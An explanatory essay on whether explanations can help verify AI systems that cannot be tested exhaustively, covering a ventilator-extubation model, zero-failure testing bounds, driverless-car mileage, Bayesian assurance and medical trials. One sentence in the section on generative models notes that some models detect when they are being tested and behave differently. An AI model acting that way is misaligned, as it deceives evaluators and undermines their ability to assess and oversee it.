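# Explainability in the verification of adaptive AI systems that cannot be tested exhaustively

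## What do explanation, verification and adaptation mean here?

Explainability in machine learning is the effort to give people a usable account of how a model arrives at its outputs. Verification, an older idea from engineering, means showing by objective evidence that a system meets its stated requirements. Both matter in fields such as medicine, aviation and finance, where somebody has to approve a system before it goes into use. Approval usually rests on behavioural testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the outputs without looking at how the system produced them. Some learned models have so many possible inputs, vary so much in their answers or change so often that no set of tests can cover them. This is why people hope that an explanation of how the model works could supply some of the missing confidence. In the modest version of this hope, explanations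 add useful evidence to tests. An argument for that does not establish the ambitious version, in which explanations can replace tests.

A hospital example makes the terms concrete. An intensive-care patient who cannot breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, and a mechanical ventilator pushes air through it. Staff must eventually remove the tube, a step called extubation. The patient may need the tube back, sometimes urgently, if they remove it too early, but waiting too long means more discomfort and a continuing risk of pneumonia. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, a model built from layers of simple numerical units, to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. It takes 25 facts about the patient, such as heart rate, oxygen supply and degree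 of sedation, and returns a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. No hospital had yet used the model on patients.

### Software with and without a specification

Suppose the ventilator also runs an ordinary alarm program. Engineers write a requirement (sound the alarm when airway pressure passes a set limit), turn it into a design and then into code, and test the parts and the whole against what they wrote. Anyone who doubts the alarm can trace the requirement to the code that implements it. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, call this process deductive, because people write down the rules that govern the system's behaviour. A learning algorithm works inductively, extracting its rules from examples, so the specification has to cover the training data and the learning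 process as well as the code.

The extubation model's only stated safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". This doesn't specify the right output for a lightly sedated 78-year-old on pure oxygen. The network computes its answer using numbers fitted to past patients, and there is no document to check that answer against. Developers often use human performance as the standard instead, but Jia and colleagues point out that this is unreliable because clinicians differ from one another, vary over time and may disagree about the best treatment.

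Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which means showing by objective evidence that a system is right for its intended use. For the alarm, verification shows that it sounds at the set limit, and validation shows that an alarm at this limit serves patients. The extubation model has to be assessed almost entirely by validation, because there is so little to verify it against. Jia and colleagues also expect explanations to help most with validation. Clinicians can look at the factors behind the outputs and judge whether they make medical sense, even though nobody specified those factors as requirements beforehand.

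The word "validation" can be confusing because machine-learning researchers also use it in a different sense. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which covers the same ventilator task, describes training a network on 1,839 hospital admissions, tuning its design on a "validation dataset" of 229 and measuring its performance on another 231. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the second group "tuning data" in its glossary of AI terms, and avoids "validation" there because the word has a specific meaning in device regulation.

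Assurance is justified confidence that a system behaves as intended where people use it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence includes test results and can include explanations. Tambon and colleagues adopt a definition of certification in which an outside party confirms in writing that a product conforms to specified requirements.

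### Three kinds of adaptation

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after assessment. In a locked model, by contrast, the parameters (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed after approval. Under the FDA glossary's definition, a locked model must also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. The extubation network meets both conditions.

A generative model, which produces text or images, can be locked, with every parameter frozen, and still behave variably. Its outputs may differ from run to run because the software draws them partly at random, or because earlier text in the conversation has changed the context. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes systems that take open-ended requests and respond differently to similar inputs. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence about such a model than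 about the extubation network. Regulators have not settled how to assess these products. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until October 2026, is a discussion paper and sets no policy.

A model updated in steps stays locked between releases. The developer retrains it, tests the result and ships a new version. Retraining can change more than the developer intended. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, note that the same data, code and algorithm may yield a different model because training involves chance. In the United States, a manufacturer can obtain advance permission for planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe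 the modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original.

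A model that keeps learning in use changes its own parameters as new cases arrive, and there may be no fixed release to test. Staff at the webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) said that a change control plan may cover such models, and suggested that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can do. They also asked manufacturers to state whether a change applies globally or locally, since local changes could leave two hospitals running different models under one approval.

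Few medical devices go on learning in use, although this is permitted in principle. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, but Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write that devices on the market are generally locked. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no explicit provision for approving algorithms that go on learning after deployment. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the EU's separate AI Act does permit predetermined changes without a new assessment if the manufacturer has documented them in advance. Even so, manufacturers often choose static models because updates may trigger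 a costly new assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Stepwise updating, by contrast with learning in use, is already routine enough to have its own documentation procedures.

A locked model's accuracy can fall without any change to its parameters, for example when a hospital starts admitting sicker patients or buys different monitors. The FDA glossary calls this data drift. It is a change in the operational profile, which is the set of inputs a system receives in use and how often it receives each one.

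### Explanation methods, by what goes in and what comes out

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a human-readable account of why a model gave an output (a local explanation) or of how it works in general (a global one). Some methods only require running the model and reading its outputs, while others need its parameters or training data, which a manufacturer may not give to an outside assessor.

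An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, needs no separate explanation method because people can read and check its structure directly. An invented tree for the ventilator task might first check whether the patient is heavily sedated and, if so, continue ventilation. If not, it would continue ventilation when the oxygen setting is above 50% and extubate otherwise. A tree or weighted sum with hundreds of inputs can still be too complex for people to follow. The other methods in this list produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a trained model that people cannot read directly.

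Surrogates replace the opaque model with a simpler imitation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. The result could be "near this patient, each ten-point cut in the oxygen setting lowers the score by 0.04". At best, the formula holds only for patients very similar to this one.

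Feature attributions give each input a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates these scores with a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. An input's score is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. An exact calculation for the ventilator model's 25 inputs would need more than 33 million combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores. In Afdideh and colleagues' analysis of a model that predicts sepsis, the top-ranked inputs were the patient's length of stay in intensive care, the variability of that figure and the last recorded temperature.

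Other attribution methods use the network's internal workings, through its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. A saliency map computes the gradient for every pixel of an image and displays the result as a heat map, which might show a bright patch over one lung in a chest X-ray. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies each input's average by its change from the baseline. DeepLIFT is a faster, related method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. Jia and colleagues applied it to the ventilator network. Averaged over all patients, it ranked sedation first and the oxygen setting second.

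A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. Generating one requires only the ability to run the model and some rules about what may change (a patient's age may not). Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman with a score of 0.93. One differed in five ways, including a lower pressure setting and a successfully completed breathing trial, and scored 0.44.

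One could find influential training examples by deleting each past patient in turn, retraining the model and measuring how a given prediction changes. Retraining that many times is impractical for large datasets, so influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model and its training data. For one test patient, the output is a list of the 15 past cases that improved the prediction most and the 15 that worsened it most.

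Concept-based methods explain predictions in the user's own terms. A clinician supplies examples of a concept, such as X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, and a method such as TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) looks for a matching pattern in the network's internal activity. It then measures how strongly the concept influences a prediction, and might show that more fluid raises the "continue ventilation" score in most images.

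Researchers can also inspect a network's internals to find out what its parts compute, without relying on a ready-made vocabulary. One technique generates the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit, which might be an image full of curved edges. Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious research programme of this kind that aims to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations.

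Some practices are called explanation even though they don't examine how the model works. Liu and Yu present subgroup analysis, which reports accuracy separately by age, sex or scanner type, as the most straightforward way to meet the call for explainability in China's device guideline. Surveys of explanation methods also list adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err. Both can be very informative, but they are behavioural tests, and counting them as explanations would wrongly suggest that explanation had replaced testing.

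### Who the explanation is for

McDermid and colleagues identify six reasons people seek explanations: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, challenging a decision, and continual improvement of the system. They also identify eight groups of stakeholders, including insurers and the courts. The table below adapts their scheme to five audiences, and the developer's entry follows Jia and colleagues.

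| Audience | When | Question to settle | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | During training | Do the data or the model need repair? | Influential training examples |
| Assessor | Before approval | Is the model fit for this use? | Global: interpretable models, influential examples |
| Operator (here, the clinician) | When the output appears | Should I act on this output? | Local: counterfactuals, interpretable models |
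| Affected person (here, the patient) | At the decision or afterwards | Should I contest it? | Local: feature attributions |
| Accident investigator | After an incident | What went wrong, and could it recur? | Local and global together |

These differences affect what counts as evidence. The counterfactual for the 78-year-old may help her doctor plan the next few hours, but it is of almost no use to an assessor, because approval concerns every patient the model will be used on. Conversely, a ranking averaged over thousands of patients may reassure an assessor and still be a poor guide to the unusual patient in front of the doctor. An explanation short enough for a patient has also probably left out what an investigator would need. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, describe explanations as moving between comprehensibility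 and completeness, with the audience judging what is comprehensible.

As McDermid and colleagues stress, these methods describe what influences a prediction, but they do not justify that influence to any audience. The extubation network gives weight to sedation because doing so produced accurate results in training. Clinicians have to judge whether sedation deserves that weight, and the people who chose the training data have to answer for that choice themselves.

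## Why is exhaustive testing impossible, and what can finite testing show?

The extubation network is small, but nobody could test it on every patient record it might receive. Even if a tester rounded each of its 25 inputs to one of ten values, 10²⁵ possible records would remain. A computer checking a billion of them every second would take about 317 million years.

Image inputs are much harder to test exhaustively. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, about enough for one handwritten digit, has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which makes 256⁷⁸⁴ or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures. Nearly all of these are visual noise that no camera would produce, but excluding the noise still leaves far too many to test. If each pixel in a single picture in mid-greys can stay as it is or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 10³⁷⁴ versions of that picture, and a person couldn't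 tell them apart.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of ten such prompts, not counting the model's replies. No one could test them all, and the FDA has said that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable.

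### What a run of passes proves

Testers can only sample. Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run of passes so long that a system failing at rate p, or at any higher rate, would get through it at most 5% of the time. In symbols, (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

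n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 tests without a failure. A useful approximation is n ≈ 3/p. If one test fails, the same claim needs 4,742 tests in total. The extubation network's developers measured its performance on 231 admissions. If each admission counts as one test, even a perfect score would have supported only a claim of fewer than about 1.3 failures per 100 admissions.

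The 95% means that a system too unreliable for the claim would pass the test at most one time in 20, which is different from a 95% chance that this particular system is good. The bound also doesn't show where the remaining failures lie, and they could all affect one kind of patient.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. The level usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace this figure to regulators' requirement that no such failure be expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type, which for a modern type means 100 million to a billion flights. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours,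 or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side reduces this to 342 years.

### The classic results on ultra-reliable software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

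Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models as a way around this. These models extrapolate the improvement in reliability as engineers fix each bug. They fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment and asked how long testing would take to reach the target. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

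Redundancy can make failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, so that at least two versions must fail together to cause harm. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, joint failures occur on about three inputs in a trillion. To establish that independence, however, testers would have to measure joint failures at the same tiny rates. The limited evidence available was against independence. Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard enough that different programmers get the same ones wrong.

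The one exception is a system that receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. At one input an hour, roughly the pace of the extubation network, testing would take 32 years on one computer, or less than two weeks on 1,000. Computing time therefore need not be the obstacle for a slow medical predictor. But clinicians would also have to judge whether each extubation output was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging outputs often takes longer than running the program.

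Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. If a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at one half. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

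They also showed why debugging slows down. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Faults that often cause failures show up early and get fixed. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, so confidence in the repaired program must be partly rebuilt.

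Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated test campaigns feasible, but confidence in the results still depended on trusting the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether an output counts as correct. They also objected that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of systems, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

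### Miles on the road

Driverless cars brought the argument to a wider public. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

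| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show the rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

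The top row repeats the zero-failure bound. The other rows are more realistic because they allow for cars that sometimes crash. They show that ordinary crashes are frequent enough to count before a car goes on sale, but deaths are too rare.

A decade later, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver and says it has had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Statistical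 methods work well here because the differences are large and the events are common.

At the human rate, however, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few to tell a somewhat safer car from a somewhat more dangerous one. Waymo also accumulated these miles in public service, so they could not have informed the original decision to deploy the cars. The company changed the system while it was accumulating them.

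### The two assumptions, and how adaptation breaks them

The zero-failure bound holds only if testers draw their cases from the operational profile, so that each kind of input appears in testing as often as it does in use, and if the system does not change during or after the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these conditions as very demanding, even for a modest target of one failure in 1,000. Using a system "randomly" does not reproduce its operational profile, and the test oracle, which determines whether each test passed, has to be correct. If reviewers overlook half of all failures, 2,995 apparent passes support a claim of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

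A shift in the operational profile can raise a network's failure rate even if its parameters stay the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the extubation network fails on one in 10,000 ordinary patients but on one in 50 patients with a certain lung disease. At the hospital that tests it, 1% of patients have the disease, so the overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, and the network has a 41% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The hospital then becomes a referral centre, and the share of patients with the disease rises to 20%. The failure rate is now about 4 in 1,000, four times the level that the tests appeared to rule out.

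Updates violate the other assumption, because passing 2,995 tests is evidence only about the version tested. Unless someone can argue that the next version is no worse, testing has to start over, which is why retesting after updates is such a burden. A model that keeps learning in use is even harder to test, since it may never stay the same for 2,995 tests. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability and noted that a changing one would need even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

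Some researchers try to model how a system's reliability changes as it is updated. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. It tracks disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Such models can reveal a trend, but the trend can be extrapolated only if future updates resemble past ones.

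Both assumptions are hard to meet for generative models, even locked ones. Their answers depend on the conversation so far, so testing isolated prompts does not sample their behaviour in long conversations. To meet the assumptions, testers would have to treat each whole conversation as one test and sample conversations as they occur in real use. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and their behaviour in the test may then be a poor sample of their behaviour in use.

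Spacecraft engineers face the same difficulty with machines that change their functions through software. Ono, Selva and colleagues propose probes that would reconfigure themselves on arrival at moons nobody has visited, in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026). They write that the range of possible states and behaviours "expands dramatically", and that engineers can no longer assume they can fully specify the behaviour in advance. Testers of such a probe have no operational profile to sample from, because the purpose of the mission is to discover the environment.

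### Better tests

Random sampling requires many tests, so testers can select cases more deliberately, but whether this helps depends on the purpose of the tests. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many faults as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Most methods for selecting cases deliberately are suited to debug testing.

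Combinatorial testing, for example, rests on the idea that many faults need only two or three inputs to take particular values at once, so testers can aim to cover every small combination instead of every full record. If the extubation network had 25 yes-or-no inputs, there would be 33.5 million full records, but eight well-chosen records would contain every possible pair of values for any two inputs. However, a fault that needs four conditions at once can go undetected, and the method makes little sense for images, because a small group of pixels has no meaning by itself. The eight records also don't follow the operational profile, so passing all of them doesn't give a failure rate.

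Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm instead of a fixed list of tests. The algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and earns a reward when the system fails. It loses reward for unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to produce the most plausible accident that it can find. Researchers used the method on aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to driving. Discovering that a system fails when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb just as a sensor misreads the distance is far more useful than recording another thousand uneventful miles. When the search finds no failures, however, there may be none or the algorithm may have missed them, and the failures it does find may be plausible only in the simulator.

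Importance sampling, a related technique, can estimate a system's failure rate in normal use from deliberately difficult tests. If testers make a dangerous situation 100 times more common than it is in traffic, they count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. The correction is only as accurate as their estimate of how common the situation is in traffic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that methods of this kind typically require a validated simulation or similarly detailed data.

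Another approach is to measure how much of the system the tests have exercised. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes modified condition/decision coverage, the rule for the most critical aviation software. Tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome. They must also show that each condition can affect the decision by itself. For an alarm that sounds when pressure is high and nobody has muted it, three tests are enough: high pressure and unmuted, high pressure and muted, and normal pressure and unmuted.

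Neuron coverage applies this thinking to neural networks by counting the units that at least one test input activates. The rationale is that units no test has activated may contribute to behaviour nobody has seen, so testers should look for inputs that activate them. Goodloe objects that full coverage is easy to achieve but "not very meaningful". Unlike a branch in the alarm code, a single unit does not correspond to a requirement. The network's behaviour also depends on which units are active together. Even a network of 1,000 units has up to 10³⁰¹ on-off patterns, and a few inputs can activate every unit once while producing almost none of those patterns.

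Coverage can reasonably be defended as a way to steer the search towards faults, even if it proves nothing, provided the faults are real. But inputs distorted to activate a new unit may not resemble anything the system will ever receive. Dong and colleagues describe newer coverage criteria that address this problem by accounting for the distribution of real inputs, but these criteria also aim to find errors and don't show how often errors occur.

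Dong and colleagues' assessment method divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often real inputs fall into each cell, and measures the fraction of inputs in each cell that the model misclassifies. Weighting these fractions by the frequencies gives an estimate of the probability that the model will misclassify a random input in use. Each test provides more information because the method assumes that all inputs within a small enough cell have the same correct answer. The method is designed for models that have finished training, and it still requires the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in use.

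### What earlier evidence can add

All the figures so far apply to testers who know nothing about the system beforehand. Testers usually know something, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it in the calculation. They state a degree of belief before testing, called a prior, and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini's 50:50 rule is the special case in which the testers start with no knowledge of the system.

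Assessors can choose priors that are too optimistic, so researchers at City St George's, University of London, and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a strict engineering target. The result is the least favourable one obtained from any prior consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims about autonomous cars.

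The reduction in testing can be calculated from Salako and Muhammad's formula. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is negligible, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 10% of belief is on a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. The tests then have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 9/19 with p = 0.001. That takes 747 failure-free tests instead of 2,995, because the assessor had most of the final confidence before testing began. The two figures do not have quite the same meaning, since the 95% is now a degree of belief about this system.

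Bloomfield and Rushby are more optimistic, arguing that if we have 95% confidence that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They combine this with bootstrapping, in which operators deploy a few copies first. A fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year needs only 10,000 hours of testing beforehand, and the first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second. This makes the aircraft figures achievable. Bootstrapping exposes the earliest users to more risk than later ones, and it works only while the future resembles the past, so they list software updates among the issues an assessor must address.

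A single failure can undo much of the confidence gained from successful tests. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, a safety monitor in a driverless car has met a 95% confidence requirement and then makes one mistake. If the assessor knows whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, but has assumed only a tiny minimum for the overall error rate, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of further success restores it, because a good monitor might almost never make that type of mistake. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred can regain 95% confidence after a finite run. Coarse records can therefore lead to a more favourable verdict than detailed ones, which Salako and Muhammad call dangerously optimistic. Their calculations also assume a stable operational profile, though they cite recent methods for carrying evidence across a software change when there is reason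 to think the change was an improvement.

The result then depends on where the initial 90% or 95% probability comes from. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n past attempts, its probability of succeeding on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a track record needs 18 proven successes and no failures to justify 95%. Expert analysis also has a mixed record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive studies declaring accidents sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

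In aviation, prior confidence comes mainly from a near-complete understanding of how the system works and why its design excludes the known hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at learned models by experiment and the models' internal workings are opaque. They would rather surround such a model with simpler safeguards than trust it. An explanation that gave assessors reliable knowledge of how the model works could supply some of the missing confidence. Assessors would then need fewer tests, as with the 747, but they would still need some.

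## Does inference from tested to untested cases require an explanation?

A passed test is useful only if it is evidence about untested cases. Some researchers think inferring from tested to untested cases always requires a theory of how the system works, so good test scores for a system nobody understands are poor evidence about its next input. Others point out that doctors have relied for decades on treatments they could not explain, because trials showed the treatments worked. Whether testers need an explanation depends on what they want to claim about the untested cases. They can estimate an average failure rate for a stable stream of inputs without knowing anything about the mechanism. To make a claim about one rare input, a new hospital or a new version of the model, they need further reason to think the tested cases resemble the untested ones in the ways that matter.

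### Crash tests and a talking toy

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that testers need a theory, and begins with the example of car crash tests. American regulators crash a new car at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), and European testers use a similar speed of 50 km/h. Testers do not repeat the test at each lower speed. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and a slower car has less speed to lose on impact, so it decelerates less sharply and the force on it is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore protect them at any lower speed. Testers can also use the theory to choose which crash to stage, since a pass at 20 km/h would be little help in predicting the result of a crash at 50 km/h.

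Drug trials use theory more loosely. Pharmacologists expect a patient's weight to affect how strongly a drug acts, so they set doses by weight and recruit patients of different weights. They expect results from patients of a given weight to hold for future patients of similar weight.

Deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, have no counterpart to mass or body weight. Training adjusts up to billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and the network can end up relying on any correlation that improves the fit, even one that makes no sense. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to every question containing "Do you see a", and others that classified all sports pictures as tennis. Because nobody knows which features of an input a network relies on, nobody can say which untested inputs resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. Regulators therefore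 can't choose a representative benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and a high score on one doesn't justify claims about untested cases. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to disclose the training data and the network's design, but this doesn't solve the problem.

Their example is a children's toy with a chatbot inside. A regulator wants to know whether the toy refuses dangerous requests, and writes six test questions, three dangerous and three harmless. The toy responds correctly to all six. All the dangerous questions, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", contain the word "help", and none of the harmless ones do. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would also get a perfect score, but it would comply if a child asked it to "provide instructions for building a bomb".

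The word "bomb" also appears in every dangerous question and in none of the harmless ones, so the toy might be relying on that instead. The six results are consistent with both of these rules and with the rule the regulator hoped for. A tester who suspected the "help" rule could check it with one more question, such as "Can you help me tie my shoes?" Even a guess about the mechanism is useful here because it helps the tester choose what to test next.

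The crash argument needs more than Newton's law, which only gives the force. A car whose airbag fails to inflate in crashes below 40 km/h could pass the test at 50 km/h and fail to protect its driver at 35 km/h. Engineers know to check for this because they know that an airbag has a trigger. The inference from one speed to another is sound only if their theory covers everything in the car that affects the outcome, and the test at 50 km/h can't show that it does.

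### A device with 20 inputs

The same problem arises in a device simple enough for us to count every case. It has 20 yes/no inputs and therefore 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. Its designers say that only four of the inputs affect the output. If this explanation is correct, testers can settle the device's behaviour completely with 16 tests, one for each combination of those four inputs, instead of 1,048,576. They can set the other 16 inputs however they like.

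Suppose the device has a hidden fault that makes it give the wrong output whenever ten of the other inputs take particular values. A random case meets all ten conditions with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If testers set the supposedly irrelevant inputs at random, the 16 tests miss the fault 98% of the time. Even 1,000 uniformly random tests miss it about 38% of the time ((1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰). Testers would need 3,067 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

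If the testers run 1,000 random tests and see no failures, the zero-failure bound lets them claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000 fail. This claim is true, since the actual rate is just under 1 in 1,000, and they can make it without knowing how the device works. They would be wrong to conclude that only four inputs matter in all of the million cases, even though all 1,000 results agree with that conclusion.

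A more systematic search for influential inputs does no better. Testers could take a random case, flip each of the 16 supposedly irrelevant inputs in turn, and check whether the output changes. Several explanation methods judge an input's importance in roughly this way. The output changes only if the starting case meets all ten conditions or is one short of meeting them, which is true of 11 cases in 1,024. Each search takes 17 runs, so 58 searches take 986 runs, and they will miss the fault 53% of the time, which is worse than random testing. An explanation that testers infer from the device's behaviour can therefore miss the same faults as their tests.

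The claim that only four inputs matter therefore needs separate support. An engineer could open the device and find that the other 16 wires are unconnected, and for some learned models a mathematical proof can show that the other inputs have no effect. Weaker support also helps. Suppose an inspection makes testers 90% sure that only four inputs matter, and the only alternative they consider is the ten-input fault. The 16 tests leave their confidence at about 90%. Another 1,000 random passes raise it to 96%, because a faulty device would pass them all only 38% of the time. If the testers had been only 50% sure after the inspection, the same passes would have raised their confidence to 73%.

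### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this demand for mechanisms holds learned models to a standard that much of medicine doesn't meet. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over time, and identified London as the figurehead of those who value accuracy above explanation.

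Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, calls medical decisions of this kind "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors have seen that a treatment is associated with a good result, but they have no theory that explains why. McCoy and colleagues (2022), whom Blackman and Veerapen also quote, give paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples of treatments whose mechanisms doctors don't fully understand.

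Researchers can use a randomised trial to test whether a drug works without knowing how it works. If chance decides which patients receive the drug, the treated and untreated groups should be alike on average in everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. Researchers can then attribute a sufficiently large difference in outcomes to the drug. This is why evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks evidence by how well the study method reduces bias, puts trials above reasoning from mechanisms.

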